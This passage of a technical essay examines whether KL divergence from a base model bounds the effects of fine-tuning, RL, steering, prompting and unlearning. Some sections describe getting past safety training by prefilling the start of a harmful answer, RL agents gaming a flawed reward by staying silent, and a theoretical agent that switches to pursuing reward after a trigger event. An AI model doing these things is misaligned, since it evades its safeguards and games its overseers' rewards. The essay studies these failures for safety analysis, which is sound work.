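where B is the range of possible scores, H is the maximum number of tokens in an answer, and k is the average KL(base‖edited) per token along the base model's answers to the old task's prompts. The limit follows from the chain rule and Pinsker's inequality. For multiple-choice questions with one-token answers, 0.05 nats can change accuracy by at most 16 percentage points. For 200-token answers, the same KL per token again guarantees nothing.

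Luo, Wang and colleagues point out that KL on the new task can stand in for k only if the two tasks have similar prompts. In their experiments with models that reason about images, penalising KL on the new task did not prevent forgetting and made the new task harder to learn. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) instead applied the penalty to samples of earlier data, and found that this prevented forgetting better than further next-token training on the same samples.

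Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, analyse a simplified model whose outputs are a mixture of old and new behaviour. If the two kinds of behaviour never produce the same text, the KL between two such mixtures splits into separate parts for

- the change in how often each behaviour occurs;
- changes within the old behaviour, weighted by its share of the outputs;
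- changes within the new behaviour, weighted by its share.

Suppose the base model shows an old behaviour half the time and a new one the other half. An edit that cuts the old behaviour's share to 1 per cent nearly eliminates that behaviour and gives a KL(base‖edited) of 1.6 nats. Another edit could keep both shares at half and change only the distribution of outputs within the new behaviour, by 3.2 nats. The overall KL would also be 1.6 nats, but the model would not forget the old behaviour.

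In this model, supervised training on new data alone drives the old behaviour's share to zero, even if the model being trained already represents both behaviours correctly. RL towards a target that includes the old behaviour disturbs it only to the extent that the old and new behaviours overlap, and the disturbance shrinks exponentially as they move apart. KL should therefore track forgetting among supervised runs, where more training means both more KL and less of the old behaviour. It should fail to track forgetting across methods when one of them can change the new behaviour separately from the old one.

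Similarity between tasks further complicates predicting these losses from KL. *Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied a form of training in which a copy of the model that has seen extra information, such as a solution, guides every token the model writes. After training on mathematics, the model's accuracy rose from 32.7 to 56.4 per cent on competition problems but fell from 62.9 to 58.7 per cent on graduate-level science questions. Performance mostly improved on the tasks most and least similar to the training task, and the largest losses were on tasks of intermediate similarity.

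Wang and colleagues also calculate how much of the KL is unnecessary. Raising a model's success rate from s to α requires at least

α · ln( α / s ) + (1 − α) · ln( (1 − α) / (1 − s) )

nats per answer, so going from 40 to 90 per cent takes at least 0.55. Training that also imposes a particular wording or layout uses more. They predict that this excess causes extra forgetting, but the prediction takes the law of Shenfeld and colleagues as an assumption and so does not provide independent support for it.

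Forgetting also has a threshold, whereas KL rises with any change in the probabilities. A model that always picks the likelier of two options loses a correct answer only when the wrong option overtakes the right one. Moving the right and wrong options from 55 and 45 per cent to an even split takes a KL(base‖edited) of 0.005 nats, while moving them there from 90 and 10 per cent takes 0.37. The same KL can therefore change many answers on a test where the model was unsure and none on a test where it was confident.

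This makes it risky to extrapolate from small changes. In *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, Su and Zhang (2026) tracked how much more probable each correct answer was than the alternatives. A linear approximation predicted the effects of small weight changes with correlations of 0.974 to 0.998, but five predictions of forgetting based on it failed. In a model with 0.6 billion parameters, forgetting a fact took a weight change about 18 times as large as any on which they had checked the approximation. If KL still grew with the square of the weight change at that size, it would be more than 300 times as large. An intervention that does no visible damage at a small KL budget may therefore do a great deal of damage at a larger one.

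The same limit may explain why weight changes weighted by Fisher information predicted forgetting poorly in the toy task. For small changes, this measure approximates KL on the old task. It is still better to consider the direction of a weight change than its size alone. In *MixSD* (2026), forgetting correlated at only 0.02 to 0.34 with the size of the change, but at 0.56 to 0.82 with its alignment with directions to which the base model's predictions were sensitive.

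### Prompts and steering vectors

The proven limit also applies to prompts and steering vectors, because it depends only on the two models' output probabilities. While the intervention is active, a low KL on questions with one-token answers guarantees a small change in accuracy on those questions. A low KL on neutral prompts gives the same assurance only for abilities that those prompts exercise.

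The law of Shenfeld and colleagues is harder to extend to prompts and steering vectors. They do not know why KL on a new task predicts damage to old ones. One plausible reason is that all tasks share the same weights, so a large change for one task tends to affect others. A prompt need not have that effect. In the Golden Gate Bridge example, the instruction barely changed answers to unrelated questions, so its KL on the target questions would greatly overstate its effect elsewhere. Testing the law would require running the same unrelated benchmarks with prompts and steering vectors, at several levels of KL, and checking whether the results fall on the fine-tuning curve.

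Two interventions with equal KL on one set of text can still differ in how many inputs they affect. Fine-tuned weights affect every input, including languages and subjects that nobody measured. A prompt affects only the conversations that contain it, and a steering vector affects only the tokens at which the software adds it. Suppose a fine-tuned model and a steering vector both measure 0.05 nats per token, and a company needs the new behaviour in one request out of ten. It can switch the vector on for that request and leave the other nine unchanged, but replacing its model with the fine-tuned one would change all ten.

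The gap depends partly on how the company uses each method. A vector that is always on can also do damage in contexts that weren't measured. A company can keep the base model and send only some requests to the fine-tuned one, which LoRA makes easy because its add-on can be removed.

Interventions also differ in how long their effects last. Removing a prompt or a vector immediately returns the KL on any given text to zero, but answers already written under its influence stay in the conversation and can affect later ones. Undoing fine-tuning requires either the original weights or changes stored in a removable add-on; otherwise, further training starts from the changed model. The lost abilities may still be recoverable. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research in which a little retraining or a carefully chosen prompt restored some of them.

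Context distillation, which trains a model to behave as if it had read a text that is no longer in its prompt, can have the same KL as prompting with that text but a more lasting effect. In Padmanabhan and colleagues' version, a frozen copy of the model is given the start of a document and predicts a later sentence. The model being trained is given only that sentence and learns to match the copy's predictions. If it matched them perfectly, its KL from the base model on those sentences would equal that of putting the start of the document in the prompt. But the prompt affects only the conversations that include it, while the changes from training remain in all later conversations. On the news documents, this method raised the Qwen model's accuracy on questions about the news from 15.5 to 44.2 per cent. It caused much less forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning, but the model still lost 3.0 points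 in instruction following and 5.5 in mathematics on tests unrelated to the news.

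## Averages and rare events

The studies of forgetting compare average KL with average loss of accuracy. Premise 4 is that the average can represent the whole distribution of KL over tokens and prompts. This fails for tokens because one large change can matter more than many small ones with the same average. It also fails for responses because, even when the average KL is tiny, users can regularly see a response that the base model almost never writes.

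### Two ways to spend 4 nats

Suppose two interventions each produce 4 nats of KL divergence over a 200-token response, an average of 0.02 nats per token. One concentrates all 4 nats on a single token. That is enough to guarantee a token the base model would choose 1.8 per cent of the time, such as a "Sure" at the start of an answer to a request it would normally refuse. The other adds 0.02 nats at every token, which can turn an even choice between two words into a 60–40 choice, so the model might write "do not" a little more often than "don't".

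In both cases, a complete response gives the same amount of evidence, on average, about which model wrote it. But the single large change determines whether the user gets an answer, while the 200 small ones affect only the answer's style.

### Reinforcement learning changes few tokens

Real interventions differ in this way too. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions of it that other developers had trained by RL on problems with checkable answers. SimpleRL was trained with a conservative recipe, while DAPO had no KL penalty and looser limits on each update. The researchers measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the original model at every position in the trained models' solutions to problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. It was close to zero at more than 98 per cent of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83 per cent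 for DAPO.

Jensen–Shannon divergence can't exceed ln 2 (about 0.69 nats), and Meng and colleagues chose it partly to keep a few extreme positions from dominating their statistics. KL has no upper bound, so the same changes would probably look even more concentrated in a few positions if measured with KL.

To find out whether the few divergent positions matter, they let one model write a solution and had the other choose the token wherever the divergence exceeded a threshold. *Sparse but Critical* gives these results for AIME 2024, counting only the swaps that changed the token:

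| Main writer | Model choosing the swapped tokens | Tokens changed per solution | Share of tokens | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | SimpleRL | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Original | 29 | 5% | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| Original | DAPO | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Original | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

Changing 4 to 10 per cent of the tokens was therefore enough to transfer or erase the whole benefit of training. The swapped tokens were usually ones that the original model also ranked highly. At divergent positions, the trained model's first choice was among the original model's top three more than 80 per cent of the time for DAPO and 90 per cent for SimpleRL.

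Supervised fine-tuning of the same model changed many more positions. Changing a single training setting can also alter the pattern. In a smaller model trained with DAPO, a tighter limit on updates left fewer positions with high divergence but increased the divergence at the most extreme ones. Either of those two runs could have the higher average divergence, and the average would not show how they differ.

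### Prompts and safety training

The effect of a prompt also varies from token to token. *Steer Like the LLM* took responses that Llama-3.2-3B had written under an instruction to be sycophantic, ran the model over them again without the instruction, and compared the activations. The instruction changed the activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others, whereas steering usually adds the same vector at every token. The paper compared activations, not KL, and even adding the same vector everywhere produces a different KL at each position. Still, a prompt and a steering vector with the same average KL are unlikely to have the same KL at each token.

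Safety training is the best-known example of KL being concentrated in a few tokens. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) used a jailbroken model to generate harmful answers to 330 harmful requests, then measured KL(edited‖base) along those answers. The edited models were the chat versions of Llama 2 and Gemma, and the base models were the versions without safety training. The KL was much higher at the first few tokens than later, so most of the budget went to the opening words.

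The first few words of a reply strongly affect whether the model goes on to give a harmful answer. Llama 2's chat version began 96.1 per cent of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When Qi and colleagues made the base Llama 2 model, which had no safety training, begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful replies fell from 68.6 to 2.1 per cent. Safety training is also easy to defeat because it changes the model most at these first positions, and an attacker can skip them by supplying the start of a harmful answer. As the researchers supplied more of the harmful answer, the chat models' rate of harmful replies rose from near zero to over 50 per cent.

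Two models with equal average KL on harmful requests can therefore differ greatly in how well they resist this attack. Qi and colleagues added training examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. This increased the KL at later positions and often made the model more robust.

The problem persists in some models but is no longer universal. *SafeSteer* (2026) still describes its starting model's guardrails as concentrated in the first few tokens. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess the user's intent before it decides whether to help, and the divergence from training spreads over the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades. In *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains reasoning models, KL stays high throughout responses to safety prompts and very low on general ones. *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (2025), which optimises each response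 separately, reports a KL of around 5 nats at most positions and nearly 8 at some later ones.

### What a tiny average permits

An average over responses can hide even more than an average over tokens. Suppose that some kind of response, such as one that contains a working password, has probability a under the base model and b under the edited model. The formula for the minimum KL needed to raise a success rate applies here too:

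response KL(edited‖base) ≥ b · ln( b / a ) + (1 − b) · ln( (1 − b) / (1 − a) )

An edit reaches this minimum if it keeps the relative probabilities of responses within each group the same. Raising the probability from one in a million to one in a hundred then takes

0.01 × ln(10,000) + 0.99 × ln(0.99 / 0.999999) = 0.092 − 0.010 = 0.082 nats

Over 200 tokens, that is about 0.0004 nats per token, less than a hundredth of the 0.05 that Kaneko and colleagues allowed for steering. So little KL is needed because KL averages the logarithm of the probability ratio. The event becomes 10,000 times as likely, but this contributes only 9.2 nats, and only in the one response in a hundred where the event occurs.

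For an event that starts at one in a million, the minimum KL rises as follows:

| New probability | KL per response | KL per token over 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00036 | 0.0000018 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.082 | 0.00041 |
| 1 in 10 | 1.06 | 0.0053 |
| 1 in 2 | 6.21 | 0.031 |
| Certain | 13.8 | 0.069 |

A budget of 0.05 nats per token, or 10 nats per response, would let the event's probability reach 76 per cent. Making an event certain takes −ln a nats, where a is its probability under the base model, so 20 nats is enough for an event with a probability of 2 in a billion.

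These figures show what a KL budget allows. There is no reason to expect an ordinary steering vector for politeness to concentrate its KL on responses about passwords. The danger is greater when a process searches for rare responses, as RL does when a flawed reward happens to favour them.

Sampling can also miss the change. A response with a probability of 1 in 100 needs 299 samples to have a 95 per cent chance of appearing at least once. If it doesn't appear, the average log-ratio of the sampled responses is −0.01 nats, which looks like noise around zero. Exact next-token KL does better when the rare response branches off from ordinary ones at one recognisable token. But the KL at that position is only 0.082 nats, which is almost zero when averaged over 200 positions.

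### When reward errors have heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) raises this weakness as an objection to KL penalties in RLHF. It treats the training reward as the sum of a response's true value and an error, and considers the case where the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. Enormous errors are then rare but not extremely rare.

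For any heavy-tailed reward with a finite mean, some edited model has an average reward as high as one likes and a KL as close to zero as one likes. In the proof, the edited model's probability of a reward above a high threshold t is raised to c/t, where c is a constant. Those rewards exceed t, so they add at least about c to the average. The KL is roughly (c/t) · ln( (c/t) / a ), where a is the original probability of exceeding t. As t rises, c/t shrinks faster than the logarithm grows, so the KL falls towards zero.

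For example, let the probability of a reward above t be 1/t³ for every t of at least 1. The average reward is 1.5, and c = 10 gives:

| Threshold | Original probability of exceeding it | New probability | Rise in average reward | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 15 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 1,000 | 15 | 0.020 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a quintillion | 1 in 100,000 | 15 | 0.00029 |

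A rise of 15 is about 17 standard deviations here. If the reward were normally distributed, a gain that large would require a KL divergence of at least 150 nats, according to the bound from the RLHF literature.

This extra reward may not reflect better responses at all. If the true value has light tails, it can't rise much while the KL is near zero, so the model can get a huge reward while being no more useful than the base model. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target.

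The theorem guarantees that such models exist, but not that training will find them. It also requires the heavy tail, so the construction fails for a bounded reward, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Kwa and colleagues prove the opposite result for light-tailed error. If the error is independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes the optimal model's true value grow without limit.

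The reward models tested in "Catastrophic Goodhart" looked light-tailed. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model were approximately normal, though its scores for random strings of tokens were ambiguous. If 1 per cent of responses were the highest-scoring string found in a separate search, the average reward would rise by only about 0.02. This change would require 13.35 nats of KL divergence, because the Llama model's probability for that string was around e⁻¹³⁴⁰. The search covered only a small fraction of all possible strings.

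Light tails don't guarantee that a higher reward means a better response, since Gao and colleagues saw rewards rise while quality fell. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors and true value are not independent in practice, and that whatever earns a response an undeserved score also makes it worse. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF works with flawed rewards.

### When the base model only imitates

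The second objection concerns the base model. A low KL from it is reassuring because people trust it to behave roughly like the humans whose text it learned from. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model can be close to an imitation of humans without being close to the humans themselves.

Suppose that those people would never do some harmful thing, and that the base model gives it a probability of one in a million. KL(people‖base) is then only 0.000001 nats, so the imitation is nearly perfect by that measure. If an edited model does the harmful thing once in a hundred responses, KL(edited‖base) can be as low as 0.082 nats. Yet KL(edited‖people) is infinite, because the edited model does something the people never do. KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, so two small divergences from the base model put no limit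 on the divergence between the other two.

Cohen and colleagues also prove a stronger result for an idealised predictor that considers every computer program that might have produced the behaviour it has seen. It gives shorter programs more weight, and each extra bit of length halves the weight. The argument has four steps:

1. Take any program that imitates people, and add an instruction to switch to pursuing the highest reward once some event happens for the first time.
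2. Until that event, the two programs make identical predictions, so no amount of past data can favour one over the other.
3. The longer program therefore keeps a fixed share of the shorter one's weight, which depends only on the length of the addition.
4. An RL agent can act out the longer program after the event. Each added bit costs it at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

If the addition took 100 bits, the agent could pursue reward for the rest of its existence while using at most 69 nats of KL divergence in total. More training data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that have never happened before, and that number falls extremely slowly.

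Language models are not such predictors, so Cohen and colleagues tested whether the mechanism also appears in practice. Mixtral, an open-weight language model, played a student in a conversation, and an RL agent built on the same model played the teacher. The agent earned more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. The agent's design capped its total KL from Mixtral at 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others. Over the maximum transcript length of 256 tokens, those caps average 0.04 and 0.08 nats per token, close to common steering budgets.

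The agents learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, which was apparently safer than letting the student speak. The agents used most of their KL on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so staying silent added almost no KL. GPT-3.5 Turbo judged the unmodified teacher better in 85 per cent of comparisons with the 10-nat agents and 89 per cent with the 20-nat agents.

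Cohen and colleagues then lengthened the conversation without raising the budget, which lowered the KL per token. Empty replies remained about as frequent with 10 nats and became more frequent with 20. Judged by average KL per token, the longer conversations would have looked closer to normal. They therefore advise developers to think in terms of total KL, because switching to a bad pattern adds to the KL once and the pattern can last indefinitely.

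The experiment supports only part of the theory. Silence is a simple pattern that the base model readily continues, but the results do not show that high-reward behaviour is generally simple. The agents could also optimise against a crude reward, whereas steering with a fixed vector involves no such optimisation.

### Limits on the worst case

KL does give one protection against rare events. If KL(edited‖base) is finite, any event with zero probability under the base model also has zero probability under the edited model. Total variation, the largest change in the probability of any event, does not guarantee this. With a limit of 0.01, even an event that is impossible under the base model can reach a probability of 1 per cent. Cohen and colleagues consider total variation a worse constraint than KL for this reason.

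Stricter measures than KL divergence limit the ratio between the two models' probabilities more directly. The strictest is the maximum log-ratio, the largest value of ln( q(y) / p(y) ) over all responses y that the edited model can write. If it is at most k, the edit cannot make any event more than eᵏ times as likely.

Between KL and the maximum lies the family of Rényi divergences. The one of order r is

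D_r(edited‖base) = 1/(r − 1) · ln Σ q(y)^r · p(y)^(1 − r)

It approaches KL as r approaches 1 and the maximum log-ratio as r goes to infinity. A higher order gives more weight to responses whose probability rose by a large factor. At order 2, an event with base probability a can reach at most a + √( a(1 − a)(exp(D₂) − 1) ). The table compares how far each measure lets a one-in-a-million event rise:

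| Measure | Limit of 0.1 nats per response | Limit of 10 nats per response |
|---|---|---|
| KL(edited‖base) | 1.2% | 76% |
| Rényi divergence of order 2 | 0.033% | 15% |
| Maximum log-ratio | 0.00011% | 2.2% |

The stricter measures are harder to estimate. For an event that rises from one in a million to 1 per cent, the order-2 divergence is 4.6 nats, but nearly all of it comes from the 1 per cent of responses that contain the event. A sample without any of those responses gives an estimate near zero, as it does for KL. The maximum is even harder to estimate, because it may occur in a response that nobody ever samples. Neither measure adds up over tokens as KL does, although summing the largest log-ratio at each position gives an upper limit on the maximum for a response.

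That limit loosens quickly as the output gets longer. Top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.9 has a log-ratio of at most 0.105 at each token. Over 200 tokens, this allows a log-ratio of 21, which would make a sequence more than a billion times as likely.

### Methods with a built-in limit

Best-of-n sampling limits how much more likely a rare kind of response can become. Such a response can be selected only if it appears among the n draws, and the chance of that is at most n times its base probability. The best of 64 can therefore raise a one-in-a-million event to at most 64 in a million. Another method with the same KL divergence, 3.17 nats, could raise it to 27 per cent, so methods with equal KL can have very different worst cases.

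Quantilizers have the same kind of limit by design. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the proposal by its researcher Jessica Taylor. A 0.1-quantilizer ranks the actions that a trusted distribution might produce and picks at random from the top 10 per cent. No action becomes more than 10 times as likely, so the expected amount of any kind of harm is at most 10 times what it would be under the trusted distribution, even if nobody specified that harm in advance.

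For normally distributed rewards, a 0.1-quantilizer raises the average reward by 1.75σ and best-of-10 raises it by 1.54σ. Both make any outcome at most 10 times more likely, so their maximum log-ratios are equal, but the quantilizer has the higher KL, at 2.30 nats compared with 1.40. An optimiser limited only by a KL of 2.30 nats could gain up to 2.15σ, so the quantilizer's factor-of-10 limit reduces the possible gain by about a fifth.

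The guarantee weakens when an agent makes many choices. Ten separate choices, each with a factor of 10, allow a factor of 10 billion for the whole sequence. The guarantee also depends on how risky the trusted distribution already is, since 10 times a substantial risk is a large risk. Carey (2019) showed in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that quantilizers give the best guarantee when the unstated part of the goal can lower a score without limit but can raise it only by a limited amount. In other cases, plain imitation or plain optimisation can give a better guarantee.

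Carey also tried quantilization in three simulated games with flawed rewards by training networks to imitate the best-scoring human demonstrations. The quantilizers did better on the true goal than agents that optimised the flawed reward. The strictest quantilizer did clearly better than imitation of all the demonstrations in one game, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than full imitation in the other two.

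Cohen and colleagues propose changing the base model instead. Their pessimistic imitator keeps several plausible models of human behaviour and assigns each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns it. If one of those models is correct, a KL limit measured from the imitator is at least as strict as the same limit measured from the humans. The imitator's probabilities add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks a person for help. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of this imitator for language models, and a system tied closely to human behaviour may also fall short of superhuman performance.

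### Near access-freeness

Copyright protection is a practical reason to limit probability ratios. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) defines a model as k-near access-free if, for every prompt and every copyrighted work in its training data, its outputs diverge by at most k bits from those of a safe model that never saw the work. If the divergence is the maximum log-ratio, the model is at most 2ᵏ times as likely as the safe model to produce something similar to the work. A model is extremely unlikely to reproduce a long text it has never seen, so the probability can remain tiny even after being multiplied by a large factor.

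Vyas and colleagues also allow ordinary KL, but then the guarantee requires the log-ratio to stay close to its average in nearly every response. They add δ, the probability that it does not, to the bound. This condition matters in the rare-event example, where the log-ratio is −0.01 in 99 per cent of responses and 9.2 in the rest. If the range around the average includes only the ordinary responses, δ is 0.01, which is the probability that the bound was supposed to keep small.

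One method from Vyas and colleagues filters responses. It draws a response from the original model, compares its probability with the safe models' probabilities, and rejects it if any log-ratio exceeds a threshold. It repeats this until it accepts one. If it accepts half of its draws, each response takes two draws on average, the guarantee loosens by one bit, and the probability of some events can change by as much as 50 percentage points. Training the safe models takes additional compute. Vyas and colleagues train two, each on half the data, and each copyrighted work must appear in only one half.

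The same filter could cap the ratio between a steered or fine-tuned model and its base model. With a cap of 2 nats, it would reject the rare 1 per cent of responses in the example and accept the rest. But if a steering vector averaged 10 nats per response, the filter would reject nearly all of the steered model's responses, because ordinary ones would exceed the cap too.

Near access-freeness sets a limit on every response, but *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a model that meets this definition can still enable verbatim copying. The definition limits what a user can extract with one prompt, if that prompt does not depend on the training data, but a user can combine the answers to many prompts. The limit can also fail when a prompt is built from a work's ideas, which copyright does not protect.

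### Reporting the distribution

The easiest remedy is to publish quantiles of the KL alongside its average, since anyone who has computed next-token KL already has the numbers. Meng and colleagues plot quantile curves for Jensen–Shannon divergence. In the opening example, both interventions average 0.02 nats per token, but the spread-out one has a median and a maximum of 0.02, while the concentrated one has a median of zero and a maximum of 4.

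Quantiles of the log-ratio over whole responses serve the same purpose for rare events, but they need many samples and give no guarantee about responses outside the sample. If none of 299 sampled responses exceeds some log-ratio, one can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of all responses do. Lowering that limit to one in a million at the same confidence takes about 3 million samples, again with none exceeding the log-ratio.

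## Unlearning and the choice of reference model

Premise 5 is that KL divergence should be measured from the base model. Unlearning tests this premise because it aims to remove something the base model learned, such as a person's private details or the text of a book. A good method keeps the model close to the base model on most prompts but moves it far away on prompts about the removed material.

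### Forget set, retain set and retrained model

Unlearning divides the training data into a forget set, whose influence the developer wants to remove, and a retain set, on which behaviour should stay the same. Ideally, the resulting model behaves as if it had never been trained on the forget set. Training a new model on the retain set alone would achieve this, but it takes too much compute for a large language model, so researchers look for edits that approximate the retrained model with less compute.

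Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) built *TOFU*, a benchmark small enough that retraining takes little compute. They had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each, then fine-tuned language models on all 4,000 pairs. The fine-tuned model is the base model here, and the forget set covers 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. The retrained model is a fresh copy of the original model, fine-tuned only on the other authors. Because the authors are fictional, it can't know anything about the ones left out.

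### The standard loss

One of the four methods that Maini and colleagues tested is KL minimisation, which trains the model to reduce

−(average loss on the forget set) + average KL(base‖edited) on the retain set

Each update has three steps:

1. Take some answers from the forget set and compute the usual training loss, which is the average of −ln of the probability that the model gives to each correct token.
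2. Draw examples at random from the retain set, run the base and edited models over the same text, and average the exact next-token KL(base‖edited).
3. Change the weights so that the forget loss rises and the KL falls.

*Unlearning What Matters* (Wu and Zhou, 2026) still uses this penalty, with an adjustable weight. Wu and Zhou chose the direction KL(base‖edited) because it penalises the edited model for giving low probability to tokens that the base model was confident about, as happens when the edited model loses a fact it was meant to keep. *CALIBURN* (2026) cites Maini and colleagues for the penalty but writes it in the opposite direction, as KL(edited‖base).

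The two halves of the loss are badly matched. The KL penalty has no gradient at the start, because the two models are still identical. The forget loss has no upper limit, and its gradient grows as the model forgets. A formula in *Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) implies that the total size of this gradient on the logits is 2(1 − q), where q is the probability of the correct token. That is 0.1 when q is 0.95 and 1.96 when q is 0.02. The gradient is therefore about twenty times as large once the fact is almost gone, and nothing in the loss makes training stop there.

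After two passes through the forget set, a Llama 2 model trained this way answered a question about one author's future plans with a phrase that trailed off into "running running running". Two later studies, *Editing as Unlearning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) and *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026), used the method as a baseline and found that it could also unlearn too little. The table shows the percentage overlap between the unlearned models' answers and the correct ones. The studies calculate overlap differently, so only scores within a row are comparable.

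| Study | Model and data | Forget set | Retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | Llama 2 7B, real-world facts | 0 | 0 |
| Li | Llama 2 7B, invented contracts | 82 | 98 |
| Li | Mistral 7B, real-world facts | 0 | 0 |
| Li | Mistral 7B, invented contracts | 8 | 34 |
| Lin | Llama 3.1 8B, invented authors | 47.9 | 50.4 |
| Lin | Qwen3 8B, invented authors | 16.8 | 19.1 |

Lin and colleagues' Llama model scored 49.8 on the forget set and 50.2 on the retain set before unlearning, and unlearning barely changed either score. Their Qwen model started at 43.6 and 43.4, and unlearning cut both scores by more than half. The model did not forget most of one set while keeping most of the other in any of the six cases. As in RLHF, adding a KL penalty does not determine how much KL a run ends up with.

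### How far perfect unlearning has to move

Suppose the forget set includes the fact that an author writes historical fiction. When asked for the author's genre, the base model gives "historical" a probability of 0.95 and "romance" 0.03. The retrained model, whose training data never mentions the author, gives "historical" 0.02. The table shows the KL divergence of several possible edits from both models. In the rows that mention only the fact, the other tokens keep their relative probabilities.

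| Edited model's answer | KL(edited‖base) | KL(retrained‖edited) |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the base model | 0 | 2.84 |
| Fact at 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| Fact at 0.02, same as the retrained model | 2.84 | 0 |
| Fact at one in a million | 3.00 | 0.18 |
| "Romance" at 0.9, fact at 0.1 | 2.84 | infinite |
| Always a nonsense word with a base probability of one in a million | 13.8 | infinite |

Perfect unlearning produces a KL of 2.84 nats from the base model at this token. A budget of 0.05 nats would only let the fact's probability fall to about 0.87, so a low KL here means that unlearning has failed. A very high KL may mean that the model writes gibberish. A KL of exactly 2.84 nats doesn't prove success either, because a model that confidently invents a romance novelist has the same KL. The first column can't separate these cases because it measures only how much the model's predictions have changed.

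Some questions about a forgotten author need only a small change in the model's answer. Suppose the base model gives "French" a probability of 0.95 when asked which language an author born in Paris speaks. The retrained model might still give it 0.9, because the birthplace suggests the answer. An edited model that stays at 0.95 would then be only 0.02 nats from the retrained one, while an edited model that lowers "French" to 0.02 would be at least 3.2 nats away. Cong, Song and colleagues (2026) prove the general version of this lower bound in *What Should Remain After Forgetting?*. They also point out that the base model is an imperfect reference on retain prompts, because some of its confidence there may come from the forget set.

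### Measuring from the retrained model

If a retrained model exists, developers can measure the unlearned model's KL divergence from it on the forget set. *The Erasure Illusion* (2025) calls evaluation "trivial" in that case, and *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2026) includes this KL among its six measures. Outside benchmarks, though, developers rarely have a retrained model, as *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* (2025) notes. If they had one, they could use it instead of unlearning.

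Maini and colleagues observe that two models trained on the same retain set with different random seeds can give different probabilities to the same answer from the forget set. A KL divergence of 0.3 nats between an unlearned model and one retrained model is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the typical KL divergence between two retrained models.

Maini and colleagues used a statistical test instead of KL. For each question about a forgotten author, they took the ratio between the probabilities of false answers and that of a true one, then tested whether these ratios had the same distribution in the unlearned and retrained models. With 2 authors to forget, the test clearly distinguished the two models for all four unlearning methods. With more authors to forget, some unlearned models passed the test, but they had become unusable.

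Cong and colleagues try to estimate the retrained model's predictions without retraining. They train one small add-on model on the forget set and similar retained examples, and another on the similar retained examples alone. At each token, they subtract the first model's weighted logits from the base model's and add the second's, also weighted. The difference between the two add-on models' logits is their estimate of what the forget set contributed. On questions that mix forgotten and retained knowledge, the method reduced leaks by 22.2 per cent compared with an earlier method that also corrects logits.

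### Uniform and refusal targets

Other methods pick a target distribution by hand. *Exclusive Unlearning* (Sasaki, Nakayama et al., 2026) makes a model forget everything outside one field, such as medicine. The model generates text, and training lowers KL(edited‖uniform) on that text, where the uniform distribution gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. Ordinary fine-tuning on medical questions preserves the model's medical skill. When the output distribution is close enough to uniform, the software replaces the output with a fixed refusal, so users don't see random tokens.

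In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the success rate of jailbreaks fell from 52.5 to 0.0 per cent on one set and from 51.1 to 0.3 per cent on another. Average accuracy on medical multiple-choice tests fell from 36.7 to 36.1 per cent. Neither half of the loss refers to the base model, and the distance from it is large by design. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a base model whose predictions have an entropy of 1 nat is 10.9 nats per token from uniform, over 200 times the 0.05 that Kaneko and colleagues allowed for steering. A KL budget would rule out the method, although the method may be a good choice for a medical assistant.

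A uniform distribution is still a poor imitation of a retrained model, because a model that has never read about an author can write fluent English about authors in general. Cong and colleagues therefore accept a uniform target only where the retrained model's output would be uniform, and a refusal only where the retrained model would refuse. Li and colleagues are more favourable to refusals, arguing that developers usually train chat models to admit ignorance about unfamiliar things, so a model without the data ought to answer "I don't know". That seems reasonable when the question is about an obscure person's address, but not when it is about the Parisian author's language.

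Singh and colleagues also use a refusal as their target, but replace KL with Jensen–Shannon divergence on both sets. On the forget set they measure the divergence from the string "No idea", and on the retain set from the base model. Their case against KL concerns the first few updates. If the model gives the first token of the refusal a probability q, the total push on the logits is

KL(target‖edited): 2(1 − q)

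Jensen–Shannon: q(1 − q) · ln( (1 + q) / q )

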